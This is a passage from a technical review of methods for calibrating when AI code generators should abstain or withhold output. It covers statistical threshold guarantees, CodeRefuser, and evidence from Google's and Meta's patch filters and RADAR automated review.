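The details of such a search are easy to get wrong. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) requires every stricter cut-off to pass as well. Taken literally, this rule can never return a threshold, because a cut-off that accepts a single program has an upper bound of 95% on its error rate even if the program is correct. The search has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough programs. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed list of cut-offs with the Bonferroni correction. Their proof does not cover their printed algorithm, which tests every observed score at the full δ and continues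 after failures.

### A worked procedure

The procedure below uses a short list of cut-offs and the Bonferroni correction to limit the error rate among accepted programs. The example's numbers are invented, but its score is about as good as the one with an AUROC of 0.92.

1. Choose the limit and the confidence. Here α and δ are both 5%.
2. Fix the score, the number of samples and the list of cut-offs, using earlier data. Here the score is the Shannon entropy of ten samples, with five cut-offs.
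3. Generate, score and label programs for the calibration tasks. Here there are 1,000 tasks, and 700 of the programs that the system would return are correct.
4. For each cut-off, count the accepted programs and the wrong ones among them.
5. Compute the exact upper bound on the error rate at confidence 1 − δ/K, here 99%.
6. Use the most lenient cut-off whose bound is at or below α. If none passes, withhold everything or collect more data.
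7. Measure coverage and the error rate once, on separate test tasks.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound (99%) | Passes the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% | yes |
| 0.4 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 4.3% | yes |
| 0.6 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 5.6% | no |
| 0.7 | 500 | 24 | 4.8% | 7.5% | no |
| 0.9 | 600 | 48 | 8.0% | 11% | no |

The procedure returns a cut-off of 0.4. A developer who looked only at the observed error rate would choose 0.7 and accept 200 more programs, but the true error rate at that cut-off could easily be above 5%.

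Fixed-sequence testing accepts 400 programs instead of 300 on the same data, with the same confidence. It runs each test at the full 5% level, which gives an upper bound of 4.8% for the cut-off of 0.6, so that cut-off passes. The bound for the next cut-off is 6.7%, and the search stops there. With ten times as many calibration tasks and the same proportions, the Bonferroni version would also accept 0.6. It would still reject 0.7, where the observed rate of 4.8% is too close to the limit.

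### Conformal abstention and guarantees on average

A weaker kind of guarantee allows more lenient thresholds. Conformal risk control keeps the expected error rate within the limit, averaged over all the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. It requires an error measure that can only rise with the threshold, such as the number of accepted wrong programs divided by all tasks. With k accepted wrong programs among n calibration tasks, the developer chooses the most lenient threshold for which:

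(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

In 2024 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this approach for question answering and called it conformal abstention. The model itself rates how similar its sampled answers are, and the system abstains when too few of them agree.

With 1,000 tasks and a 2% limit, the conformal rule allows 19 accepted errors, while a bound with 95% confidence allows only 12. The conformal rule gives more coverage, but at 19 errors about 47% of calibrations would return a threshold whose true error rate is above 2%. The average stays within the limit because the other calibrations return thresholds with rates below it. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the system for a year would probably prefer the 95% bound.

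Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), a 2026 method, was meant to extend the average guarantee to the error rate among accepted answers. It chooses the most lenient threshold at which the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of accepted answers, is at most α. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author, Zhiyuan Wang, also led the work on LEC, showed that this rule can miss its target.

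Their counterexample has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every answer with a score from 0.1 to 0.2 or above 0.6 is wrong, and all the others are correct. If the error rate among accepted answers is limited to 20%, thresholds up to 0.125 and from 0.5 to 0.625 are safe, and any other threshold breaks the limit. The researchers calculated the average error rate among accepted answers over every possible mix of 25 calibration answers, so the result, 20.8%, contains no sampling error. The rule selects the most lenient threshold that passes, so it tends to pick unsafe thresholds that happened to have few errors in the calibration sample.

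An excess of 0.8 points is small, and LEC came close to its 20% target on real questions too. The repair has a much larger drawback. It first certifies one safe threshold on separate data, then extends it by a limited number of answers. The table compares LEC with the better of the two repaired versions, both with a 20% limit.

| Questions and model | LEC: accepted | LEC: error rate | Repaired: accepted | Repaired: error rate |
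|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 16% of questions, so a system that answered everything would meet the limit, but the repaired rule still withheld more than a fifth of the answers. Learn then Test accepted more answers than the repaired rule in 51 of 60 configurations, so operators have little reason to choose the repaired rule.

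Wang and colleagues also show by example that δ does not limit the fraction of returned thresholds that are bad. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of questions, the only candidate threshold accepts every answer, and the developer has 20 calibration questions and a 20% error limit. The threshold passes only if all 20 answers are correct, which happens about once in 27,000 calibrations. The procedure therefore almost never returns a bad threshold, but every threshold it does return has a 40% error rate.

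Experiments by Dong and Shinnou suggest that this matters in practice. With a 5% limit, their exact bound returned a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits of CommonsenseQA, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. The missing correction may have contributed to the excess over the limit. When most calibration attempts fail, an operator should be suspicious of the one that succeeds and check it on new data.

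### Selective generation with fuzzing

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* certifies the error rate among accepted programs. It labels programs using tests generated by fuzzing each problem's reference solution. A tool repeatedly alters inputs to reach new paths through the solution and records the outputs, producing at least 600 tests per problem. Reference solutions are available for benchmarks, but a company would have to write them for its own calibration tasks.

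The main experiments used a 30% limit with 90% confidence and a very loose definition of "correct", under which a program could fail up to 35% of the possible tests. The method draws tests until it is 95% sure that the program passes at least 65% of all possible tests, and seven passes in a row are enough for that. The guarantee is therefore that at most 30% of the accepted programs fail more than about a third of their tests. A program that fails only on an unusual input counts as correct.

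With GPT-4o on APPS, a large set of programming problems, the policy reduced the error rate from 43.1% to 22.4% and accepted 33.7% of the programs. With DeepSeek-R1, coverage fell as the limit tightened.

| Limit on the error rate | Measured error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

The measured error rate is about 7 points below the limit in most rows. Five of these points are an allowance for wrong labels from the generated tests, and most of the rest is a margin for the size of the calibration sample. Tightening the limit from 20% to 15% eliminates nearly all of the coverage, probably in part because the default score, length-corrected token probability, separates correct from wrong programs poorly.

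Small calibration sets can also reduce coverage unnecessarily. HumanEval supplied only about 130 calibration tasks. GPT-4o's unfiltered error rate there was 20.7%, already within the 30% limit, but the policy accepted only 16.4% of the programs on average because it could not certify more. On Mercury, which had more than 1,500 usable problems, the unfiltered error rate was 17.0% and the policy accepted 99.8% of the programs. CodeLlama was so weak, and its scores so uninformative, that no threshold met the 30% limit.

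The evidence supports using the method to stay within a stated limit. But even the strictest of these limits, 15%, is far from "almost no false positives", and it applies to a loose definition of correctness.

### CodeRefuser

CodeRefuser, a system by Zhou and colleagues, can decline whole tasks. For each task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 tests, and the system groups programs whose outputs match on every test. One version declines if no group contains a large enough share of the programs, and another declines if the semantic entropy is too high. Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds using Learn then Test, with α at 0.2 and δ at 0.1.

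Models often write tests with invalid inputs, such as a negative position in the Fibonacci sequence, and correct programs may handle these inputs differently. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests that crash most programs or produce widely varying outputs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval, this filter raised precision, the share of refusals that were correct, from 44.4% to 73.3%. It can also discard valid tests that reveal real mistakes, so CodeRefuser limits how many tests it removes for varied outputs.

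A refusal counts as correct if the probability that three randomly drawn programs are all wrong is above 20%. This happens when fewer than about 42% of the model's programs for the task are correct. If 45% are correct, the system should accept the task, even though a single program is more likely to be wrong than right.

The table gives the results for the version that uses group sizes. The recall column is calculated from the reported precision and F1 scores.

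| Model | Precision, HumanEval | Recall, HumanEval | Precision, MBPP | Precision, calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0% | 68% | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.3% | 43% | 48.9% | 40.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 91.7% | 92% | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 61.4% | 72% | 69.2% | 72.1% |

Across the four models and two benchmarks, the average precision is 70.3%, compared with 44.7% for perplexity, the best of the older methods. Zhou and colleagues also used Learn then Test to calibrate perplexity, which is based on token probabilities. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, both scores kept the risk within the limit, but the system refused over 80% of tasks with perplexity and only 30% with group sizes. Calibration provides the guarantee, and a better score lets the system answer more tasks under it.

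High precision can hide many missed refusals. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval, CodeRefuser declined fewer than half of the tasks it should have declined.

Zhou and colleagues give two formulas for their guarantee. In the first, the average risk over all tasks stays below α with probability 1 − δ, and in the second, the risk of any single accepted task does. Learn then Test proves only the first. If all the programs were wrong for one task in five and the model always solved the others, a policy that accepted every task would have an average risk of 0.2. It would meet a limit of 0.2 despite accepting tasks the model never solved. In Zhou and colleagues' HumanEval experiments with two models, the risk was below the limit for more than 90% of tasks, but the theorem does not imply this.

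The average also includes declined tasks, which count as zero risk. If the system declines half of all tasks, the accepted ones can have an average risk of 0.4, twice the limit. An operator who wants to limit errors among accepted programs therefore needs a different calibration method, such as the worked procedure.

### When future tasks differ from the calibration tasks

All of these guarantees assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. A change in difficulty is enough to invalidate them. In the worked example, the cut-off of 0.4 accepts 42% of the correct programs and 1.7% of the wrong ones. If the base rate of correct programs falls from 70% to 20% and these rates stay the same, the error rate among accepted programs rises from 1.7% to 13.7%, nearly three times the certified limit. A limit on the FPR would still hold after this change, but it would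 fail if wrong programs on the new tasks had lower uncertainty scores.

The transfer results for CodeRefuser are mixed. Zhou and colleagues report no significant decline when they calibrate it on MBPP and test it on HumanEval. For three of the four models, precision fell by at most 5.3 points or rose, but for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it fell from 73.3% to 40.6%. Much of that drop could be chance, because the test set had only 66 tasks and the model's in-distribution result is based on about seven refusals per run. Both benchmarks consist of short Python functions, so moving to a company's own codebase would be a much larger change. Functional clustering provides clearer evidence that a threshold may not transfer, because its zero-error cut-off was much stricter on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench.

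Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task offers some protection when the mix of tasks shifts. In tests by Salem and colleagues, a single threshold broke its limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions shifted. They also calibrated separate thresholds for groups and subgroups, dividing δ by their number, and saw no violations in 500 trials for two models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. However, the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of the two models abstained on every question.

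For code, the groups could be programming languages, libraries or levels of difficulty. With ten groups, a 5% limit and no observed errors, each group needs at least 104 accepted programs of its own. The method protects against changes in how often known groups appear, but not against a new kind of task.

A model update changes both the base rate and the scores. Suppose an operator certifies a policy on GPT-4o that accepts a program only if all ten samples agree, then switches to Claude 4 Sonnet without changing the threshold. Based on Valentin and colleagues' figures for MBPP, the policy would then accept about twice as large a share of the tasks on which the model makes mistakes. The newer model might make fewer mistakes overall, so the error rate among accepted programs could still fall, but the old certificate no longer bounds that rate.

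Recertifying after an update can take fairly little work, because the operator can run the new model on the old calibration tasks and use the existing tests to label its programs. But if the new model saw these tasks in training, its scores will look better than they should. Errors in the tests also carry over to the new certificate. New tasks from current use avoid the first problem. At a fixed cut-off, certifying a 5% error limit takes 59 accepted programs without an error, and certifying a 1% limit takes 299.

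Each new certificate has its own risk of being wrong. An operator who recertifies every month with δ at 5% has up to a 46% chance of using at least one bad threshold during the year, if the calibrations are independent. Dividing δ by 12 reduces the yearly risk to about 5%, but raises the minimum number of accepted programs needed monthly for a 1% limit from 299 to 546.

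## Industrial evidence: Google's filters for automated bug repair

Most of the experiments so far used short, self-contained problems. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on real bugs in Google's codebase, where an agent proposes patches and a developer reviews each one before it is merged. The filters are meant to save reviewers from reading bad patches. With both filters at their strictest, the share of correct patches rose from 11% to 53%, but only 12 of 174 bugs still had a patch to review.

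The agent searches the code, edits files and runs tests, for up to 25 steps per attempt. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of 174 human-reported bugs that Google had already fixed. They counted a patch as correct if it passed a test from the developers' fix, and they withheld that test from the agent and the filters.

### Whether to attempt a bug

Before the agent starts, a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report and predicts "success" or "failure". The agent attempts the bug if the model gives "success" a probability of at least 0.5, a cut-off that the researchers chose using a separate set of bugs.

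The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts. The reported percentages imply that the filter let through 38 bugs, although the paper's diagram shows 39. The agent fixed 17 of those 38 at least once and never fixed the other 21. It never fixed 127 of the 174 bugs, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 21/127, or 16.5%. A false positive here is a bug that was not worth attempting, whereas for the patch filter it is a wrong patch.

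Success on the first attempt rose from 11% to 21%, but the filter skipped 30 of the 47 bugs that the agent could fix. The cut-off carried over fairly well from the development bugs, where 44% of the accepted bugs were fixable, compared with 45% here.

Five written guidelines in the prompt account for much of the gain. They cover, for instance, whether the report points to the exact file and whether the fix is likely to be small. Without them, first-attempt success rose only to 17%. Accepted reports averaged 1,239 characters and rejected ones 772, so the filter may partly measure how much detail the reporter supplied.

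### Whether to show a patch

The patch filter first discards patches that don't build or that break existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a specification of what a correct fix should do, using the bug report and the original versions of the files the patch changes. In a second call, the model compares the patch with this specification and outputs yes or no.

Each "yes" also gets a score, the length-corrected probability of the response, and each "no" scores zero. The researchers tried accepting every "yes", accepting only scores at or above the 75th percentile, and accepting only scores at or above the 90th. They calculated the percentiles over all patches that had passed the build and the tests.

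The specification can repeat the agent's mistake. One bug fix required different links for a certain kind of test run, but the bug report didn't specify how the program should recognise such a run. The agent guessed the wrong data field, the specification used the same wrong field, and the filter accepted the patch. Because the same model wrote the patch and the specification, their agreement was weak evidence that the patch was correct, as it is when ten sampled programs share a mistake.

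### What a percentile cut-off fixes

A percentile cut-off accepts a fixed share of patches. At the 90th percentile, the system shows the top 10% of a batch, whatever their scores. This helps when scores drift, for example after a model update. In examples from the paper's appendix, a correct patch scored 0.65 and two wrong ones scored 0.63 and 0.60. If an update lowered every score by 0.05, a fixed cut-off of 0.64 would reject all three, while a percentile cut-off would accept the same patches as before.

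A fixed confidence threshold can also be too high for any output to reach. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested a range of thresholds on AI-written code revisions, and some were higher than the confidence score of every revision.

A percentile cut-off needs a good ranking but not calibration. *When to Answer and When to Defer* warns that calibration often doesn't improve the ranking of code predictions.

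One drawback is that the system needs a batch of patches, because a single patch has no percentile. An operator could compare each new patch with last month's scores, but a model update would make those scores out of date, and the percentile was supposed to solve that problem.

A percentile cut-off also doesn't limit the error rate. A system that shows the top 10% of patches does so even when every patch in the batch is wrong, and withholds the rest even when every patch is right. In Google's data, 19% of the patches that passed the build and the tests were right, so if the system accepts the top 25% of them, at least 24% of the accepted patches are wrong, even with a perfect ranking.

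### Why a 4% false positive rate left so many wrong patches

Cambronero and colleagues report false positive rates of 28%, 13% and 4% for the three settings, but their results table implies 42% for the first. The lower figure probably includes in its denominator the wrong patches that the build and the tests had already removed, about a third of the total. Excluding those patches also reconciles two conflicting figures, 64% and 93%, for a version of the filter without the specification.

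The table applies this correction to all three settings. In the last column, the figures for the two percentile settings are calculated from the corrected FPRs, and the other two come from the paper.

| Setting | FPR as reported | FPR among patches that passed build and tests | Right patches, average over bugs | Right patches, share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and tests only | – | 100% | 14% | 19% |
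| Every "yes" | 28% | 42% | 16% | 30% |
| 75th percentile | 13% | about 19% | 21% | about 38% |
| 90th percentile | 4% | about 6% | 29% | about 52% |

At an FPR of 4%, a patch shown for an average bug was still wrong 71% of the time. Before filtering, there were about four wrong patches for every right one. The filter accepted about 6% of the wrong patches and 28% of the right ones, which left nearly as many wrong patches as right. If 81% of the patches had been right initially, the same acceptance rates would have left about 5% of the accepted patches wrong.

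The two right-hand columns differ because the agent fixes some bugs far more often than others. For example, if one bug has nine accepted patches, all correct, and another has only one, which is wrong, then 90% of the accepted patches are correct, but the average of the per-bug rates is 50%. The per-bug average is the relevant figure for a developer who receives one patch per bug.

The strict setting also withholds most of the correct patches. For an average bug that the agent could fix, the filter accepted 54% of the correct patches when it accepted every "yes", 36% with the threshold at the 75th percentile, and 16% at the 90th.

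### Both filters together

The two filters work better together than either does alone, which is a little surprising because the patch filter also receives the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a model shown a plausible patch is more likely to judge the bug fixed, while a model shown only the report judges the report's quality.

The last two columns estimate what reviewers would receive if the system showed them one randomly chosen patch for each remaining bug.

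| Filters | Bugs left | Right patches, average over bugs | Right patches shown | Wrong patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Bug filter | 38 | 21% | 8 | 30 |
| Bug filter, then every "yes" | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Bug filter, then 75th percentile | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Bug filter, then 90th percentile | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The bug filter loses more than half of the correct patches. The patch filter then removes most of the wrong patches and few of the correct ones, at least up to the 75th percentile. Part of this gain comes from running the agent 20 times per bug, which lets the patch filter pick out a good attempt among many bad ones. With a single attempt per bug, fewer bugs would have a patch left after filtering.

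The 53% average is imprecise because it covers only 12 bugs. If the agent's accepted patches for each bug were either all correct or all wrong, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 81%. The bugs also all came from one company and were fairly tractable. Each had a known fix of under 150 lines with a test, and none had a screenshot in its description.

All of these patches were meant for human review, so the study does not test running them unattended. Its results give no reason to try that, since nearly half of the patches were wrong even at the strictest setting.

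### Null pointer errors and sanitizer bugs

Cambronero and colleagues also tried the patch filter on two kinds of bug reports filed by software tools. They skipped the bug filter for these reports because they assumed that reports with a stack trace or a failing test are suitable for the agent.

The first set contained 198 null pointer errors, in which a Java program tries to use an object that does not exist. The agent worked on these during a live deployment, with at most five attempts per bug. After the build and test checks, 38% of patches were judged correct. Accepting every "yes" made little difference, but the share rose to 46% at the 75th percentile and 62% at the 90th. Code owners judged some patches and the researchers judged the rest, so 62% is not the rate at which Google's developers accepted patches.

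The other set came from sanitizers, tools that detect errors such as memory leaks while a program runs. Each of these 50 bugs had a test that reproduced it. Half of the patches that passed this test were acceptable, and setting the filter's threshold at the 90th percentile raised that share to 62%. But for the two most common types of bug, which made up 30 of the 50, the filter left the share unchanged or slightly lowered it. One type was data races, where parts of a program use the same memory without coordinating. A patch that adds a lock can stop the race and pass the filter, yet slow the program too much for a Google developer to accept it.

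Showing more patches worked better than filtering them. Given four patches that passed the reproduction test, there was a 74% chance that at least one was acceptable. This suits a team that has time to read four patches for each bug.

People also disagree about which of these patches are valid. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three raters at Google assessed 52 patches for sanitizer bugs, each using their own criteria. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three new raters who shared a written rubric for each bug reached 0.66.

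A language model using such rubrics, which people had checked against the known fix, accepted 22 of 71 invalid patches, a false positive rate of 31%. The human raters had also disagreed at first on 14 of those 22. Google's patch filter works without the known fix, so its weak results on these bugs are unsurprising.

### Thresholds set by reviewers' time

In an appendix, Cambronero and colleagues write down the costs that a threshold should balance, but leave their use to future work. Let V be the value of fixing the bug, C the cost of leaving it unfixed, H the cost of a review and p the probability that the patch is right. Showing the patch has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)C − H, and withholding it has a value of −C. The system should therefore show the patch when:

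p ≥ H/(V + C)

If a review takes half an hour and V and C add up to four hours, the cut-off is 12.5%. The average patch that passes the build and the tests, at 14%, is then just worth reading. The 90th percentile is much too strict in this case. If V and C add up to one hour, the cut-off is 50%. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every wrong patch, so it leaves out the harm from wrong code that reaches the product.

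Code editors use even lower thresholds, because a user can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company behind the editor Cursor trains its model to decide when to make a suggestion. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points and a rejected one loses 0.25, so a suggestion has a positive expected score when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. According to a 2022 analysis they cite, GitHub Copilot skipped suggestions that scored below 15%.

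Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the model had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, users accepted about the same number (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected.

In an earlier system that suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments, Google chose the threshold to meet a target precision. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* gives the target as 50%, meaning that half of the suggested edits should be right. At that setting, the model offered an edit for 52% of comments, and code authors applied 40–50% of the edits they previewed. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) reports that code authors resolved only 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying a suggested edit, presumably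 because they never opened many of the edits.

Acceptance is a poor substitute for correctness, though. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, trained a filter on 66,329 suggestions from a large technology company. It predicted acceptance with 92.2% accuracy on balanced data, but two of its most important inputs were the editor version and how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. Neither measures whether the suggested code works. The reported improvement of 140.1% over the company's existing filter implies that the existing filter was about 38% accurate, below the 50% that showing every suggestion would achieve.

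### Filters at Meta

Meta has used a yes/no filter on patches from an agent that repairs failing tests. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the filter on 244 patches that engineers had labelled, of which 57 were acceptable. The filter accepted 115 of the 187 unacceptable patches (an FPR of 61%) and 46 of the acceptable ones, so 71% of the patches it accepted were unacceptable.

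They emphasise that 86.7% of the rejections were right. But 77% of the patches were unacceptable to begin with, so rejecting patches at random would have scored 77%. (Their table appears to swap the labels of the two classes.)

From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches that had passed this filter and Meta's automated tests. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, or 25.5% of those published. The share of correct patches may have been higher, because some never got a reviewer and others arrived after someone had already fixed the test.

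Filtering worked better on a different task at Meta, screening out false alarms from generated tests. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports a trial in which language-model judges screened 600 alarms. At the chosen cut-offs, over 98% of the alarms they dismissed were false, and the filtering reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%.

Meta also merges some AI-written changes with no human review, which makes it the closest industrial case to unattended use. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that uses a model to score each change for the risk that it will cause a production incident. To skip human review, an AI-written change must by default be among the safest 20% by this score, or the safest 50% for types of change with a good safety record.

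By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Engineers reversed the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR is supposed to pick low-risk changes, such as removing unused code, so we would expect lower rates even if its review added nothing. The rates also include about 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge itself.

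Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing a cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did not reduce safety. However, they don't report separate incident rates before and after the change, and other rules may have changed at the same time.

RADAR has other safeguards besides the percentile. A language model must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, and fixed rules exclude sensitive code. Each standard task given to Meta's code-editing agent needs a 60-day record with no incidents and has a daily limit on merged changes. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can reject them.
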